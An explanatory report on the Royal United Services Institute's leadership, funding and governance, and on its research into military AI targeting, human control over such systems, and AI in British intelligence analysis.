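# RUSI's leadership and its research on military AI and AI in intelligence

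## Who leads RUSI and its work on AI

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is a think tank and registered charity that studies defence, security and international affairs. Its building is at 61 Whitehall in London, and it also has offices in Brussels and Nairobi. RUSI dates its foundation to 1831, when a group of senior officers and politicians led by the first Duke of Wellington set it up, and calls itself the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It publishes research papers, daily commentaries and a journal, holds more than 100 events a year, and trains diplomats, officials and officers.

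RUSI's governing document is a Royal Charter of 1860. Its members elect an unpaid Council of Trustees, which appoints a Director-General to run the institute day to day. Many trustees have held senior posts in the British state. RUSI's *Annual Report of the Trustees* (2025) lists a former Chief of the Defence Staff (General Sir Nick Carter), a former head of the Secret Intelligence Service (Sir Alex Younger) and two former home secretaries (Amber Rudd and Jack Straw). The current chairman is the ninth Duke of Wellington, whom the trustees nominated to succeed Sir David Lidington, a former cabinet minister.

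RUSI takes no position of its own. Under its *Funding* statement, opinions belong to the researchers and associates who express them. A RUSI paper on military AI therefore reflects its authors' views, and the Director-General may well disagree with it.

### The directors-general since 2007

Michael Clarke ran RUSI from 2007 to 2015, succeeding Rear Admiral Richard Cobbold. Clarke was an academic who had held posts at Aberystwyth, Manchester and Newcastle, and he came to RUSI from King's College London, where he was Director of Research Development. William Hague was RUSI's chairman when Clarke left. Clarke remains a Distinguished Fellow in the Military Sciences group and has no notable public record on AI.

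Karin von Hippel, who followed him in 2015, had spent nearly six years at the US State Department, most recently as chief of staff to General John Allen, the presidential envoy to the coalition against Islamic State. She had earlier worked for the United Nations and the European Union in Somalia and Kosovo, RUSI reported. Under her, the institute grew from about 55 employees to more than 120, and its annual income rose from about £6 million to more than £16 million, according to Brian Sims in *Security Matters* magazine. She also oversaw a three-year renovation of the Whitehall building, which reopened in 2023. Lidington credited her with broadening the research from military science into cyber and financial crime, sanctions and climate security.

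That growth was uneven. The Charity Commission's entry for RUSI lists income of £13.0 million for the year to March 2020, £11.1 million for the next year and £18.7 million for the year to March 2024. Income then fell by 11%, to £16.6 million, and staff numbers dropped from 132 to 118. RUSI attributed this to the end of some long projects and the departure of its open-source intelligence team, which became a separate organisation.

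Von Hippel's public comments on technology have mostly concerned the war in Ukraine. *In Helping Ukraine, We Protect Ourselves*, which she wrote with Greg Mills and Raimundo Robredo in October 2026, describes a visit to Ukrainian drone factories and argues that the West should learn from the country's battlefield innovation. This argument is about how armed forces adapt and concerns AI only indirectly.

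The trustees chose Rachel Ellehuus in 2024, and she took office on 6 January 2025. She is American and came from NATO, where she had represented the US Secretary of Defense for nearly three years. Before that she worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the consultancy WestExec Advisors, and held several posts in the Pentagon. Between 2009 and 2012 she was on exchange in the UK Ministry of Defence's Strategy Unit, where, according to RUSI, she worked on the 2010 defence review.

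Ellehuus has replaced much of the senior team. Malcolm Chalmers, Deputy Director-General since 2015, left in August 2025 to become Strategic Adviser to the Defence Secretary, John Healey. RUSI advertised for a Director of Research to replace him, and Rosalind Roberts took the post in January 2026, without the title of deputy. She had led the Foreign Office's research analysts for four years, and before that had a senior intelligence analysis role at the Ministry of Defence.

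Ellehuus has said little in public about AI itself, but she has given technology a larger place in RUSI's work. The trustees plan new research in five areas, one of which is technological change on the battlefield and in the armed forces. When Baroness Gustafsson, former chief executive of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, became a trustee, Ellehuus said RUSI was "growing our work across the intertwined areas of technology and security".

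### Who does the research on AI

Two research groups do most of RUSI's work on AI, and there is no single AI department. A programme called Disruptive Technologies, which focuses mainly on AI, draws people from both groups. The table gives the posts listed on RUSI's *Disruptive Technologies* and *Military Sciences* pages in August 2026.

| Person | Post | Staff or outside fellow |
|---|---|---|
| James Sullivan | Director, Cyber and Tech | Staff |
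| Pia Hüsch | Research Fellow, Cyber and Tech | Staff |
| Matthew Savill | Director of Military Sciences | Staff |
| Noah Sylvia | Research Fellow, C4ISR and Emerging Tech | Staff |
| Jack Watling | Senior Research Fellow for Applied Military Sciences | Staff |
| Justin Bronk | Senior Research Fellow, Airpower and Technology | Staff |
| Robert Tollast | Research Fellow, Land Warfare | Staff |
| Kenneth Payne | Senior Associate Fellow, Cyber and Tech | Outside fellow |
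| Marion Oswald | Senior Associate Fellow | Outside fellow |
| Ingvild Bode | Associate Fellow, Cyber and Tech | Outside fellow |
| Keith Dear | Associate Fellow, Cyber and Tech | Outside fellow |

The last column matters when weighing a claim because staff work for RUSI under its research management, while associate fellows have their main careers elsewhere, usually in universities, companies or government. Much of what associate fellows publish on AI appears under other institutions' names. Payne is a scholar of strategy, Oswald of law and Bode of international relations, while Dear is a former Royal Air Force officer. When an associate fellow writes a book or gives evidence to Parliament, RUSI may have had no part in it.

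Louise Marie Hurel has also worked on technology and cyber policy in Sullivan's group, although RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and National Security* page does not list her among its AI experts. In spring 2026, the group advertised a permanent fellowship in technology and national security. Other parts of RUSI also do work involving AI. The Centre for Finance and Security has two people in the Disruptive Technologies programme, and RUSI has projects on online hate and on the use of AI by Russian disinformation actors.

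Savill's group studies how AI affects the way armed forces fight. Sylvia's field is C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the systems a force uses to gather information and direct its units. RUSI's *C4ISR and Emerging Tech* programme mainly examines how AI and autonomous systems affect the speed and accuracy of military decisions. Much of the argument is about decision-support systems, software that sorts data or proposes options, such as possible targets, for a person to decide on. RUSI has discussed these issues in papers on the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons.

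Cyber and Tech focuses more on national security outside the battlefield and on AI developers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It can be closed, meaning people can use it only through its developer's service, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter it. This difference determines who can examine a model, which is why the Secure Access to Frontier AI (SAFA) Taskforce studies the security risks of letting outsiders test closed models.

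### Sponsors and independence

Research that others pay for brought in £12.3 million in the year to March 2025, or 74% of RUSI's income. Donations and grants came to £1.6 million, membership subscriptions to almost as much, and trading, chiefly the hire of rooms for events, to £0.8 million. Part of the research income is for commissioned studies, which a named sponsor, such as a government agency or company, pays for and which appear under their authors' names. One example is the study of AI that RUSI did for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

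Government contracts and grants made up about 13% of RUSI's income in the year to March 2024. According to the Charity Commission, RUSI earned £1.57 million from 20 contracts and received £0.81 million in six grants. Consolidate, a website that compiles public contracts, lists a May 2025 Ministry of Defence contract worth £410,500 for geopolitical and front-line research. Its earlier entries include a £424,800 contract from the same ministry in 2023 and a much smaller commission from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on predictive policing technology.

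The 13% may understate the role of governments, since the Charity Commission entry has no breakdown by country. Declassified UK, an investigative outlet critical of British foreign policy, examined RUSI's published funders while von Hippel was in charge. It found that the largest was the European Commission, followed by the US State Department, which gave between £500,000 and £999,000. The Foreign Office, the British Army and the arms company BAE Systems each gave up to £500,000 in 2020–21. Lockheed Martin, Airbus, Leonardo, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon gave smaller sums.

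There is little evidence that sponsors buy RUSI's conclusions. Declassified UK offers no case of a funder changing a RUSI finding, and mainly complains that RUSI's staff share the outlook of the British and American governments. *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, makes a stronger argument that funding shapes research. It covers 45 leading foreign policy think tanks, including RUSI, all of which had accepted money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons, or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. From interviews with analysts, Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that funders rarely press anyone to change a conclusion, but influence research earlier by deciding which questions and experts to pay for, which they call "perspective filtering".

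The study has limits as evidence about RUSI. It counts every NATO member as an interested government, so almost any grant from a European foreign ministry qualifies, and Egeland and Pelopidas criticise the field as a whole rather than single institutions. The study is also about nuclear weapons, though the mechanism it describes applies fairly easily to AI. A ministry buying targeting software, an arms company selling it and a technology company seeking government customers all have reason to pay for research on how to adopt AI quickly and safely, but little reason to pay for research on whether to adopt it at all. Even if every resulting paper were honest, the research as a whole would lean towards adoption. RUSI says its AI research is about how to secure "a strategic advantage" from the technology, which assumes a good deal of adoption, although the same programme also covers AI's limits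 and risks.

People also move between RUSI and its sponsors. Chalmers went to the Ministry of Defence, Roberts came from the Foreign Office, and Ellehuus came from the US Department of Defense. These moves give RUSI knowledge that an outsider could hardly get, but they may also narrow the range of views that seem reasonable there.

RUSI responds that it receives no core government funding, chooses its own research topics and turns down money that is incompatible with its independence. Senior managers monitor this and the trustees oversee it. RUSI also publishes a list of its funders each year, so readers can check who pays. But few newspaper readers will learn who the funders are. Declassified UK looked at 336 British newspaper articles that cited RUSI over two years and found none that mentioned its funders. The newspapers are at least as responsible for that omission as RUSI is.

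These safeguards protect finished studies from interference better than they protect the choice of topics from the gradual influence of funding. RUSI's researchers recognise the second problem. In 2026 its Centre for Finance and Security began a project, funded by the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, on think tanks as channels for opaque and foreign influence. Its leader, Eliza Lockhart, said that such influence works by "buying credibility, access and agenda-setting power". Her target is hidden funding, and RUSI's is largely disclosed. Disclosure lets others notice when a sponsor sets an agenda, but it does not prevent this. The trustees plan to reduce the share of income that comes from research funding, partly through a fundraising appeal for the institute's bicentenary in 2031. If that succeeds, staff will have more freedom to study questions that no customer is paying for.

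### RUSI's rules for its own use of AI

Disclosure is also the main principle in RUSI's rules for its staff's own use of AI. The *Policy for the Use of Generative AI* (RUSI, 2026) allows employees, contractors and interns to use tools such as chatbots for background reading, transcription, summaries, outlines and light editing. They may not present text that a model has wholly or partly generated as their own research. Authors who have used generative AI at any stage of the research or writing must attach a disclaimer to the published work stating what they used it for.

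RUSI staff may enter only short, generic and non-sensitive information into outside AI tools. They must opt out of data collection beforehand and delete their prompts afterwards. Because RUSI's researchers interview serving officers and officials, the limit on what they can enter rules out many of the uses that would save the most time. RUSI intends to reconsider that limit if it buys its own software.

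Staff must tell their line managers which tools they use and why, and researchers who plan to rely heavily on AI must declare it to the ethics committee. The Research Committee is responsible for the policy. A breach can lead to disciplinary action or the end of a contract.

The disclaimer is the weak point because its template has a space for the task but not for the model's name. A reader may therefore learn that an author used AI to analyse data but be unable to judge how reliable the model was. The template also includes a warning that the information may contain errors and a disclaimer of liability for how others use it, although the policy requires staff to check every output before relying on it.

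## Whether AI decides battles, and how far humans must control it

RUSI's authors disagree about whether AI gives an army its advantage or whether factories and well-organised data matter more. They also disagree about how closely people must supervise software that helps to choose targets. Both questions bear on the Digital Targeting Web, since the Ministry of Defence must decide what to build and how much of the work to leave to machines.

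### Robots or networks

Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in AI at Google and in military production at Airbus, wrote *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary RUSI published in August 2026. He argues that if uncrewed systems do most of the fighting in the next conventional war, victory will go to whoever can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. He thinks that is currently China.

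Most of his evidence concerns production. Ukraine built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by mid-2026. In the Iran war, the United States had to fire interceptors costing millions of dollars at drones costing a few thousand each, and it used up about half its Patriot missiles. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States and 26,982 in Germany. China also makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets in drone motors.

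These figures are strong evidence that manufacturing matters, but they provide little evidence about AI. Industrial robots in car plants are weak evidence about combat, and Urbanski accepts that most military robots will scout, clear mines and carry supplies. He replies that fighting machines need the same batteries, sensors and actuators as civilian ones. That supports his point about factories, but does not show how well the AI would work in battle.

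Noah Sylvia thinks AI has so far done rather little to decide battles. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), he argues that Ukraine owes its results less to AI than to integrating systems and data under strong authority. AI models need large amounts of good data, which Ukraine's decentralised forces often cannot supply. Most Ukrainian AI therefore does narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in drone video or helping a drone navigate when satellite signals fail. The Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone gun turret, can in theory engage targets by itself. Technicians and users told Sylvia that this function was immature and largely ineffective, and remote operators still control the turrets manually.

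Sylvia contrasts this with DELTA, a Ukrainian system that began as a shared picture of the battlefield and now also covers targeting and planning. Ukraine's digital ministry has credited DELTA with supporting up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office. That figure comes from the government that runs the system, and includes the contribution of the drones and their crews.

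Sylvia relies on his own observations and conversations in Ukraine. These are good evidence that soldiers leave a particular function switched off, but they cannot measure how much AI adds to the average strike. They may also soon be out of date. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in July a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, apparently the first documented deaths of this kind in the war.

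So far, Ukraine's experience supports Urbanski on mass production and Sylvia on AI. How independent drones become will largely determine which of them is the better guide to the next war. A drone that must be told where to fly is only as useful as the network directing it. If cheap drones could find and attack targets alone, the number of drones would matter more and the network would matter less.

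A force that strikes quickly and at scale may still not win. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) do not consider Israel's campaign in Gaza or the Israeli and US campaign in Iran a strategic victory so far, though they point out that both involved strikes of historic speed and scale.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is Britain's attempt to build the kind of network Sylvia favours. Radars, satellites and other sensors send data to people, who use decision-support systems to choose a response, such as a missile, artillery or electronic jamming. In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a warship detects drones approaching an island base and destroys some of them. Its data goes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the rest.

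The digital targeting web is a collection of connected systems, many of which already exist. The Army is contributing Project Asgard, which it tried out in Estonia in 2025. The Navy is contributing its Maritime Fighting Web, and the RAF is contributing a system called Nexus. Much of the remaining work is on data. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets industry six challenges, including sharing data between isolated locations, combining it, and training people to use the results.

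The government announced £1 billion for the web in 2025. It promised a first working version, or "minimum viable product", by the end of 2026 and full operational capability by the end of 2027. The UK Defence Journal (2026) reported that in February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard repeated the 2026 date but said the web was not a traditional procurement programme.

Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson identified that looseness as one problem in RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, published in October 2025. Officials had told companies that they aimed to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030. But they had set no overall measure of success, so nobody could say how much integration would be enough. Sylvia and Thomson accepted that a fixed design might become outdated, but thought a flexible programme could still have measurable goals.

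They also doubted that anyone had the authority to get the web built. Cyber and Specialist Operations Command is responsible for the outcome, but can do little to compel the Army, Navy and RAF to cooperate. A separate body, the National Armaments Director Group, handles technical delivery, and each service manages its own targeting systems. This is a serious weakness if Sylvia is right that strong authority was decisive in Ukraine.

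Procurement was also a problem, because the teams building the web would have no dedicated money to spend until 2027, the year they were due to finish it. Large companies can work unpaid until then, but small ones usually cannot, unless they subcontract or already hold a suitable defence contract. The ministry also lacked a clear understanding of its own computer systems, and appeared to have missed two deadlines for its secret-level cloud. Sylvia and Thomson expected Steadfast Defender 2027, NATO's largest exercise, to be the real test of the web.

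Sylvia made the organisational point again a year later in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026), where he calls the web a strong concept whose success depends on aligning organisations, technology and trust. RUSI has a stake in the question because its project of the same name aims to shape the programme and help the ministry set measurable targets.

### One target, from detection to strike

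Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack, deciding how, and checking the result. Tollast and colleagues illustrate its scale with a British brigade facing a Russian combined arms army. One such army has 170 drone crews. At full strength, its divisional headquarters and supporting units would add at least 40 to 45 headquarters targets, all sending radio signals and many moving.

The table shows the sequence of steps at one of those headquarters. The sequence comes from Tollast and colleagues, and some of the software tasks come from RUSI's work on Iran and Gaza.

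| Stage | Where software helps | Where a person checks | What a faster cycle costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a satellite radio signal typical of some Russian headquarters | Sorts dozens of signals at once and flags the likely match | An analyst judges whether the signal deserves a closer look | The enemy can plant false signals |
| Confirm what is there | Finds an available drone or satellite and identifies objects in its images | Targeting staff positively identify the headquarters | Troops may hit a decoy or civilians |
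| Set its priority | Ranks it against other targets | A joint board decides whether it belongs on the list of most valuable targets | Units may hit many targets without weakening the enemy's whole system |
| Choose the method | Suggests a weapon and estimates civilian harm | Staff weigh the legal limits, and an authorised commander accepts the risk or chooses jamming instead | Reviewers have less time to question the estimate |
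| Strike and assess | Compares evidence from before and after | Analysts judge whether the strike worked and whom it harmed | Errors return in later strikes |

A drone could instead inspect something a satellite had detected and send the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, completing the targeting cycle in seconds with no human involvement. Leaving out the other steps for the sake of speed might be reasonable in an empty area, but in a town those steps protect civilians.

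### Human control and speed

The usual answer to such worries is meaningful human control, the principle that a person must understand a machine's use of force and be able to direct or stop it. In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) wrote that insisting on this principle was "no longer an adequate response". The paper was a joint project with QinetiQ, a defence company that helps armed forces develop and test equipment. It appeared a week after the government's Defence AI Strategy, and QinetiQ presented it as a contribution to the debate about what being "AI ready" would require.

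Balis and O'Neill mainly object that a person can approve a decision without really controlling it. Software selects the information that reaches a commander, who may never learn what it left out. They ask whether someone who orders a lethal strike based on that information has any more control than if the machine had acted alone. They also doubt that having the software explain its output would solve the problem, because an explanation can be convincing but false.

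Their best evidence is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. After one such incident the military put people back into part of the decision process, but a Patriot then shot down another. The case shows that adding a person does not guarantee that such mistakes will stop, though it does not show that human checks are useless.

Balis and O'Neill would rather ask whether an armed force has good reason to trust the whole arrangement. They divide this into trust in the purpose, the data, the processing, the output and the surrounding organisation. They multiply the five together, so if trust in any one is zero, the total is zero. They give no scale for any of the five, so the formula is useful as a warning against ignoring a weak part, but not as a way to measure trust. They want smaller headquarters, better-trained commanders and continuing checks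 on whether a system still deserves trust.

The paper has important limits. It sets law and ethics aside, although much of the case for human control is legal and ethical. The research also ended in February 2022, before large language models entered targeting systems, and covered only narrow AI.

In March 2026 the Digital Targeting Web team told companies that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast, Sylvia and Savill reply that this misunderstands what safeguards are for. A legal review or security check adds a step, and even an automated one takes time. They compare expecting safeguards to speed up targeting with expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

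The comparison oversimplifies a little, because some checks can happen before the fighting starts. A prepared list of protected sites lets staff rule out a hospital in moments, and thorough testing may spare operators from verifying every output. A well-prepared safeguard can therefore be faster than a badly designed one, though not faster than having none. Some judgements, such as whether civilians have moved into a building, still have to wait until the last minute.

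The team's slogan matters more because not everyone in defence values the checks. Several practitioners told Tollast and colleagues that Britain's enemies ignore such rules, and that following them too rigorously was an unacceptable risk on the battlefield. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-affiliated air power centre JAPCC, makes a more respectable case for speed. It argues that the alliance cannot attack hundreds of targets a day, and that full digitisation would raise its capacity more than tenfold without extra targeting staff. Tollast and colleagues accept much of its account of the problem. They say that ministers could not approve individual strikes in a war on that scale, and that junior commanders would have to decide most of them, sometimes with serious harm to civilians.

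The two RUSI papers conflict less than they appear to. Balis and O'Neill argue that a person's presence does not make a system safe, while Tollast and colleagues argue that safeguards take time. Both claims can be true, and the first strengthens the second. If a hurried reviewer has little real control, a check is worth having only when the reviewer has the time and knowledge to reject the software's recommendations.

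RUSI's papers differ over how much to automate. Balis and O'Neill suggest that planners could start by assuming AI will do a task and add people only where they are essential or better at it. The ministry's targeting staff have since adopted a similar principle, "automation by default, human by exception". Tollast and colleagues found that practitioners lacked a shared understanding of what this would mean for their jobs, and they recommend clear rules for meaningful human control. Their position is safer for lethal decisions, because human control by exception protects people only if someone has defined the exceptions beforehand. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales sponsored their paper, but its caution about speed does not obviously serve technology companies' commercial interests.

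### Gaza and Iran

Sylvia's writing on Gaza shows how hard it is to learn what human control involves in a real war. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, he doubted reports that a system called Habsora, or Gospel, was producing finished targets. He thought it more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets, and he wrote that military lawyers had to approve each one.

By mid-2024 Sylvia had changed his view. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported that another system, Lavender, wrongly identified people about 10% of the time, and that human checks lasted less than a minute. It also reported that commanders could accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Israel's military replied that its tools only helped analysts manage intelligence. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia noted that nobody could settle the facts without access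 to the systems. But given the number of air strikes, he now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had examined each one rigorously. He concluded that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up targeting, when it could have used it to make targeting more accurate.

Sylvia blames people for this, not the technology. A model can estimate how likely it is that someone is a militant, but commanders decide how high that likelihood must be and how many civilian deaths to accept. The same software could support a stricter or looser campaign. Israel has continued to develop such tools. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) describes reports of a language model trained on Palestinians' conversations that the military had obtained through surveillance.

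Pia Hüsch, Prerana Joshi and Sylvia take the same approach to the American strikes on Iran in RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026). The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It used Maven, a Palantir system that brings data from many sources onto one screen and reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude. Maven's AI tools can identify objects, compare plans, match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm, but Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia stress that the tools do not turn raw data into an approved target without people.

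The most disputed strike hit a school in Minab and killed nearly 200 civilians according to Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia, or more than 150 according to Tollast and colleagues. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia attribute it to faulty historical data and call it a human error, probably made worse by cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports that an algorithm identified the school as a target and that human oversight failed to catch the mistake.

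These accounts are compatible. Old data could have misled the software, and people could then have missed the error. "Human error" fairly describes who should answer for the deaths, but it does not rule out that the technology helped cause them. At a slower pace, someone might have noticed that the building was a school. Outsiders cannot test this because the extent of human oversight in the campaign remains unclear, so the three authors have good reason to demand that the Pentagon account for how its procedures are changing.

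### British policy and its critics

The British government says it keeps meaningful human control over AI-enabled systems and that people remain responsible for what those systems do. According to POST, it does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement. In practice, the Ministry of Defence asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which allows closer supervision of some tasks than others. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) presents responsible use as a way to win public trust and keep operations effective, and says the case for adopting AI has grown stronger since 2022. Officials told Tollast and colleagues that they wanted to increase the speed and capacity of targeting while maintaining its quality.

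Outside critics doubt that these assurances are enough. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. They do not oppose military AI itself, but they think investment is outpacing the safeguards. The Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 Britain also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson also worry about reliance on American technology when some British policymakers regard the United States as an untrustworthy ally.

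Iain Overton of Action on Armed Violence, a group that monitors harm from explosive weapons, is more critical. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), he objects to secrecy, dependence on private contractors and weak safeguards, and in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

That last criticism is the hardest for the ministry to answer with a statement of principle. The Digital Targeting Web team's slides included a goal of finding a set number of targets in a set time, with the numbers left blank. Officials can fill in those numbers and measure progress against them, but without records of civilian harm they cannot tell whether the extra speed is causing more civilian deaths.

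## How intelligence agencies should use AI

British intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can read, and AI can help them decide what deserves attention. GCHQ commissioned RUSI's most detailed study of the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), which argued that the agencies should use AI to support analysts but not to try to predict what individuals will do.

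The three authors relied mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from the national security community. They also consulted police, companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups, and reviewed published research. BBC News' *UK spies will need artificial intelligence* described their access to British intelligence as unprecedented. Because the interviews were confidential, readers cannot trace many findings to a source. The authors also removed or reworded sensitive material in consultation with their project partners. They say this did not affect their conclusions, but outsiders cannot check what they left out. RUSI said that funders had no influence on the findings.

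The study distinguishes three broad uses of AI. It could take over routine administration, including some checks on whether staff are using databases lawfully. In cybersecurity, it could spot unfamiliar malware or unusual network traffic faster than a person could. It could also help analysts by translating intercepted calls, searching video for a face, building a picture of one person's behaviour, or sorting bulk data, which covers large numbers of people, most of them of no interest to the agencies. For analysis, the study favours "augmented intelligence", in which software gathers and flags information and a person decides what it means.

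### Predicting what individuals will do

Babuta and colleagues thought it "neither feasible nor desirable" to build AI that predicts individual behaviour, for instance to assess who might become a terrorist. Terrorist attacks are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and attackers differ too much to fit one profile. Software may also discard a detail that matters in one case because it did not matter statistically in earlier ones. Prediction nevertheless had official support at the time. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and the police wanted better ways to detect worrying behaviour, including among people they had stopped investigating. Lord Anderson reviewed their progress in 2019 and concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay".

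They cite decades of research that counts against their argument, showing that statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured human judgement. They reply that accuracy across a group can mislead an official who is judging one person, and that assessments of violent offenders work better when they include some professional judgement. They also cite a large scientific collaboration in which machine learning predicted people's life outcomes only slightly better than a simple model did. None of this research used secret intelligence data, but it suggests that more data and better methods may not be enough.

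An example with invented numbers shows why rarity matters so much. Suppose software sorts one million communications, of which 100 are relevant to an investigation, and the agency can choose between a sensitive setting and a strict one.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant communications it flags | 90% | 70% |
| Irrelevant communications it flags by mistake | 1% | 0.1% |
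| Relevant communications found | 90 | 70 |
| Relevant communications missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 1 in 112 | About 1 in 15 |

Analysts spending two minutes on each communication would need about 336 hours to read everything the sensitive setting flagged, compared with more than 33,000 hours for the whole set. The software is useful even though over 99% of its flags are wrong, because each false alarm only takes two minutes of an analyst's time and intrudes on one person's privacy. If the same software labelled people as likely terrorists, and officials put them under surveillance or arrested them, nearly 10,000 false alarms would be intolerable. Better software would reduce the number, but for half the flags to be correct while still finding 90 of the 100, it could wrongly flag only about one irrelevant communication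 in 11,000.

Much of the study's account of the technology is now out of date. Its example of rapid progress in language was GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write coherent paragraphs, and it reported a widespread belief that general AI was many decades away. By April 2025 Kenneth Payne, in RUSI's *AI Technologies and National Security*, was describing models that could reason through problems with several steps. He expected agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, to arrive soon, and they are now in common use. The study's claim that none of the uses of AI it identified could replace human judgement is therefore much less secure. Its case against using AI to predict terrorism has held up better, because attacks are still rare however capable the models become.

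### Privacy before a person looks

In the worked example, software processes the 989,911 communications that the sensitive setting leaves unflagged, but no analyst reads them. British officials and civil liberties groups disagree about whether processing alone invades the senders' privacy. When the campaign group Liberty challenged bulk powers in the High Court, the government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selected the data for examination. Liberty called that view "dangerous and artificial".

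Babuta and colleagues did not fully side with either view, but warned the agencies not to assume that automated processing is less intrusive than human reading. European judges had long held that collecting and keeping personal data can infringe someone's rights even if nobody looks at it. Several systems working together might also reveal much more than each would alone. But accurate software could spare many innocent people from having an analyst read their messages.

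On balance, AI software protects privacy if analysts would have read more messages without it, but increases intrusion if the agency would have left most of the data unexamined for lack of staff. The second case seems more likely when the agency buys the software because it has too much to read.

The European Court of Human Rights has since taken a position between the two. In May 2021 its Grand Chamber ruled on a case that the campaign group Big Brother Watch brought against Britain over an older system of bulk interception. The judges held that privacy rights apply from the moment of interception, but that the interference becomes more serious as an agency gets closer to examining what it has collected. On that view, filtering data needs safeguards, though fewer than reading it does.

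### Existing law and new guidance

The 2020 paper argued that existing law gave the agencies a sound basis for judging AI. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs most of their powers to intercept communications, obtain data or interfere with equipment. Under the Human Rights Act, any intrusion must also be proportionate. Courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure serves it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the result is fair to the individual and the public.

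Babuta and colleagues found a gap in how officials applied these rules. Authorisation focused on data collection, but AI can change how much an agency learns from data it already holds. GCHQ's analysts did have to justify each search of bulk data in writing. Babuta and colleagues wanted the agencies to keep reassessing intrusion as their methods changed, with new guidance specific to national security. They did not ask for a new statute, and they warned that too many layers of oversight would discourage innovation. Their position is reasonable for a tool that helps with a single search, but less convincing for software that looks for patterns continuously, because there may be no separate search for an analyst to justify.

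The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 has since relaxed the rules for bulk datasets about which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, such as some published records. This makes it easier for agencies to hold data that could train AI. The Act did not introduce a separate authorisation for analysing existing data with AI, so the gap that the 2020 paper identified is still left largely to internal procedures and inspectors.

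### Checking the software's conclusions

Babuta and colleagues feared that analysts would come to defer to software, so that decisions nominally made by people would in practice be automatic. They wanted agencies to test systems in live operations and to show margins of error in a form non-specialists could understand. GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, published in 2021, accepted that people cannot always work out how a deep learning system reached its conclusion. GCHQ said it would rely on testing and, where appropriate, on techniques for explaining AI. For conclusions about individuals, it would also use other evidence. Balis and O'Neill warned, in discussing targeting software, that an explanation can be convincing but false, which is a good reason to give testing and outside evidence more weight than explanations.

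How well an analyst can check the software also depends on the kind of mistake. In the worked example, analysts can identify a false alarm by reading the message, but they do not see the ten relevant messages that the software missed. The agency can estimate how many were missed only by having people read a sample of the rejected messages, which intrudes on people whom the software had cleared.

The people who act on intelligence also need to know how uncertain it is, because a minister who hears only the conclusion is even less able to question it than the analyst was. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), published by CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, examined how agencies should present AI-enriched intelligence to senior decision-makers. CETaS researchers spent seven months consulting British agencies, assessment bodies and departments. Babuta, by then the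 centre's director, told UKAuthority that AI was a critical tool for analysts but brought "new dimensions of uncertainty".

### Roland and Islay

In February 2024, RUSI held a workshop with the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a British research programme, to explore these problems through an imaginary crisis. Pia Hüsch wrote RUSI's report on it, *Using AI in an Intelligence Context Future Scenario Workshop*. The scenario is set in 2040. Roland, a powerful state that uses AI throughout its armed forces and police, holds exercises near the island state of Islay. It later invades under cover of another exercise, then tries to suppress protests in one of the occupied island's largest cities. Officials, academics and people from industry discussed each stage together and then in smaller groups. Another group considered law, ethics and the workforce.

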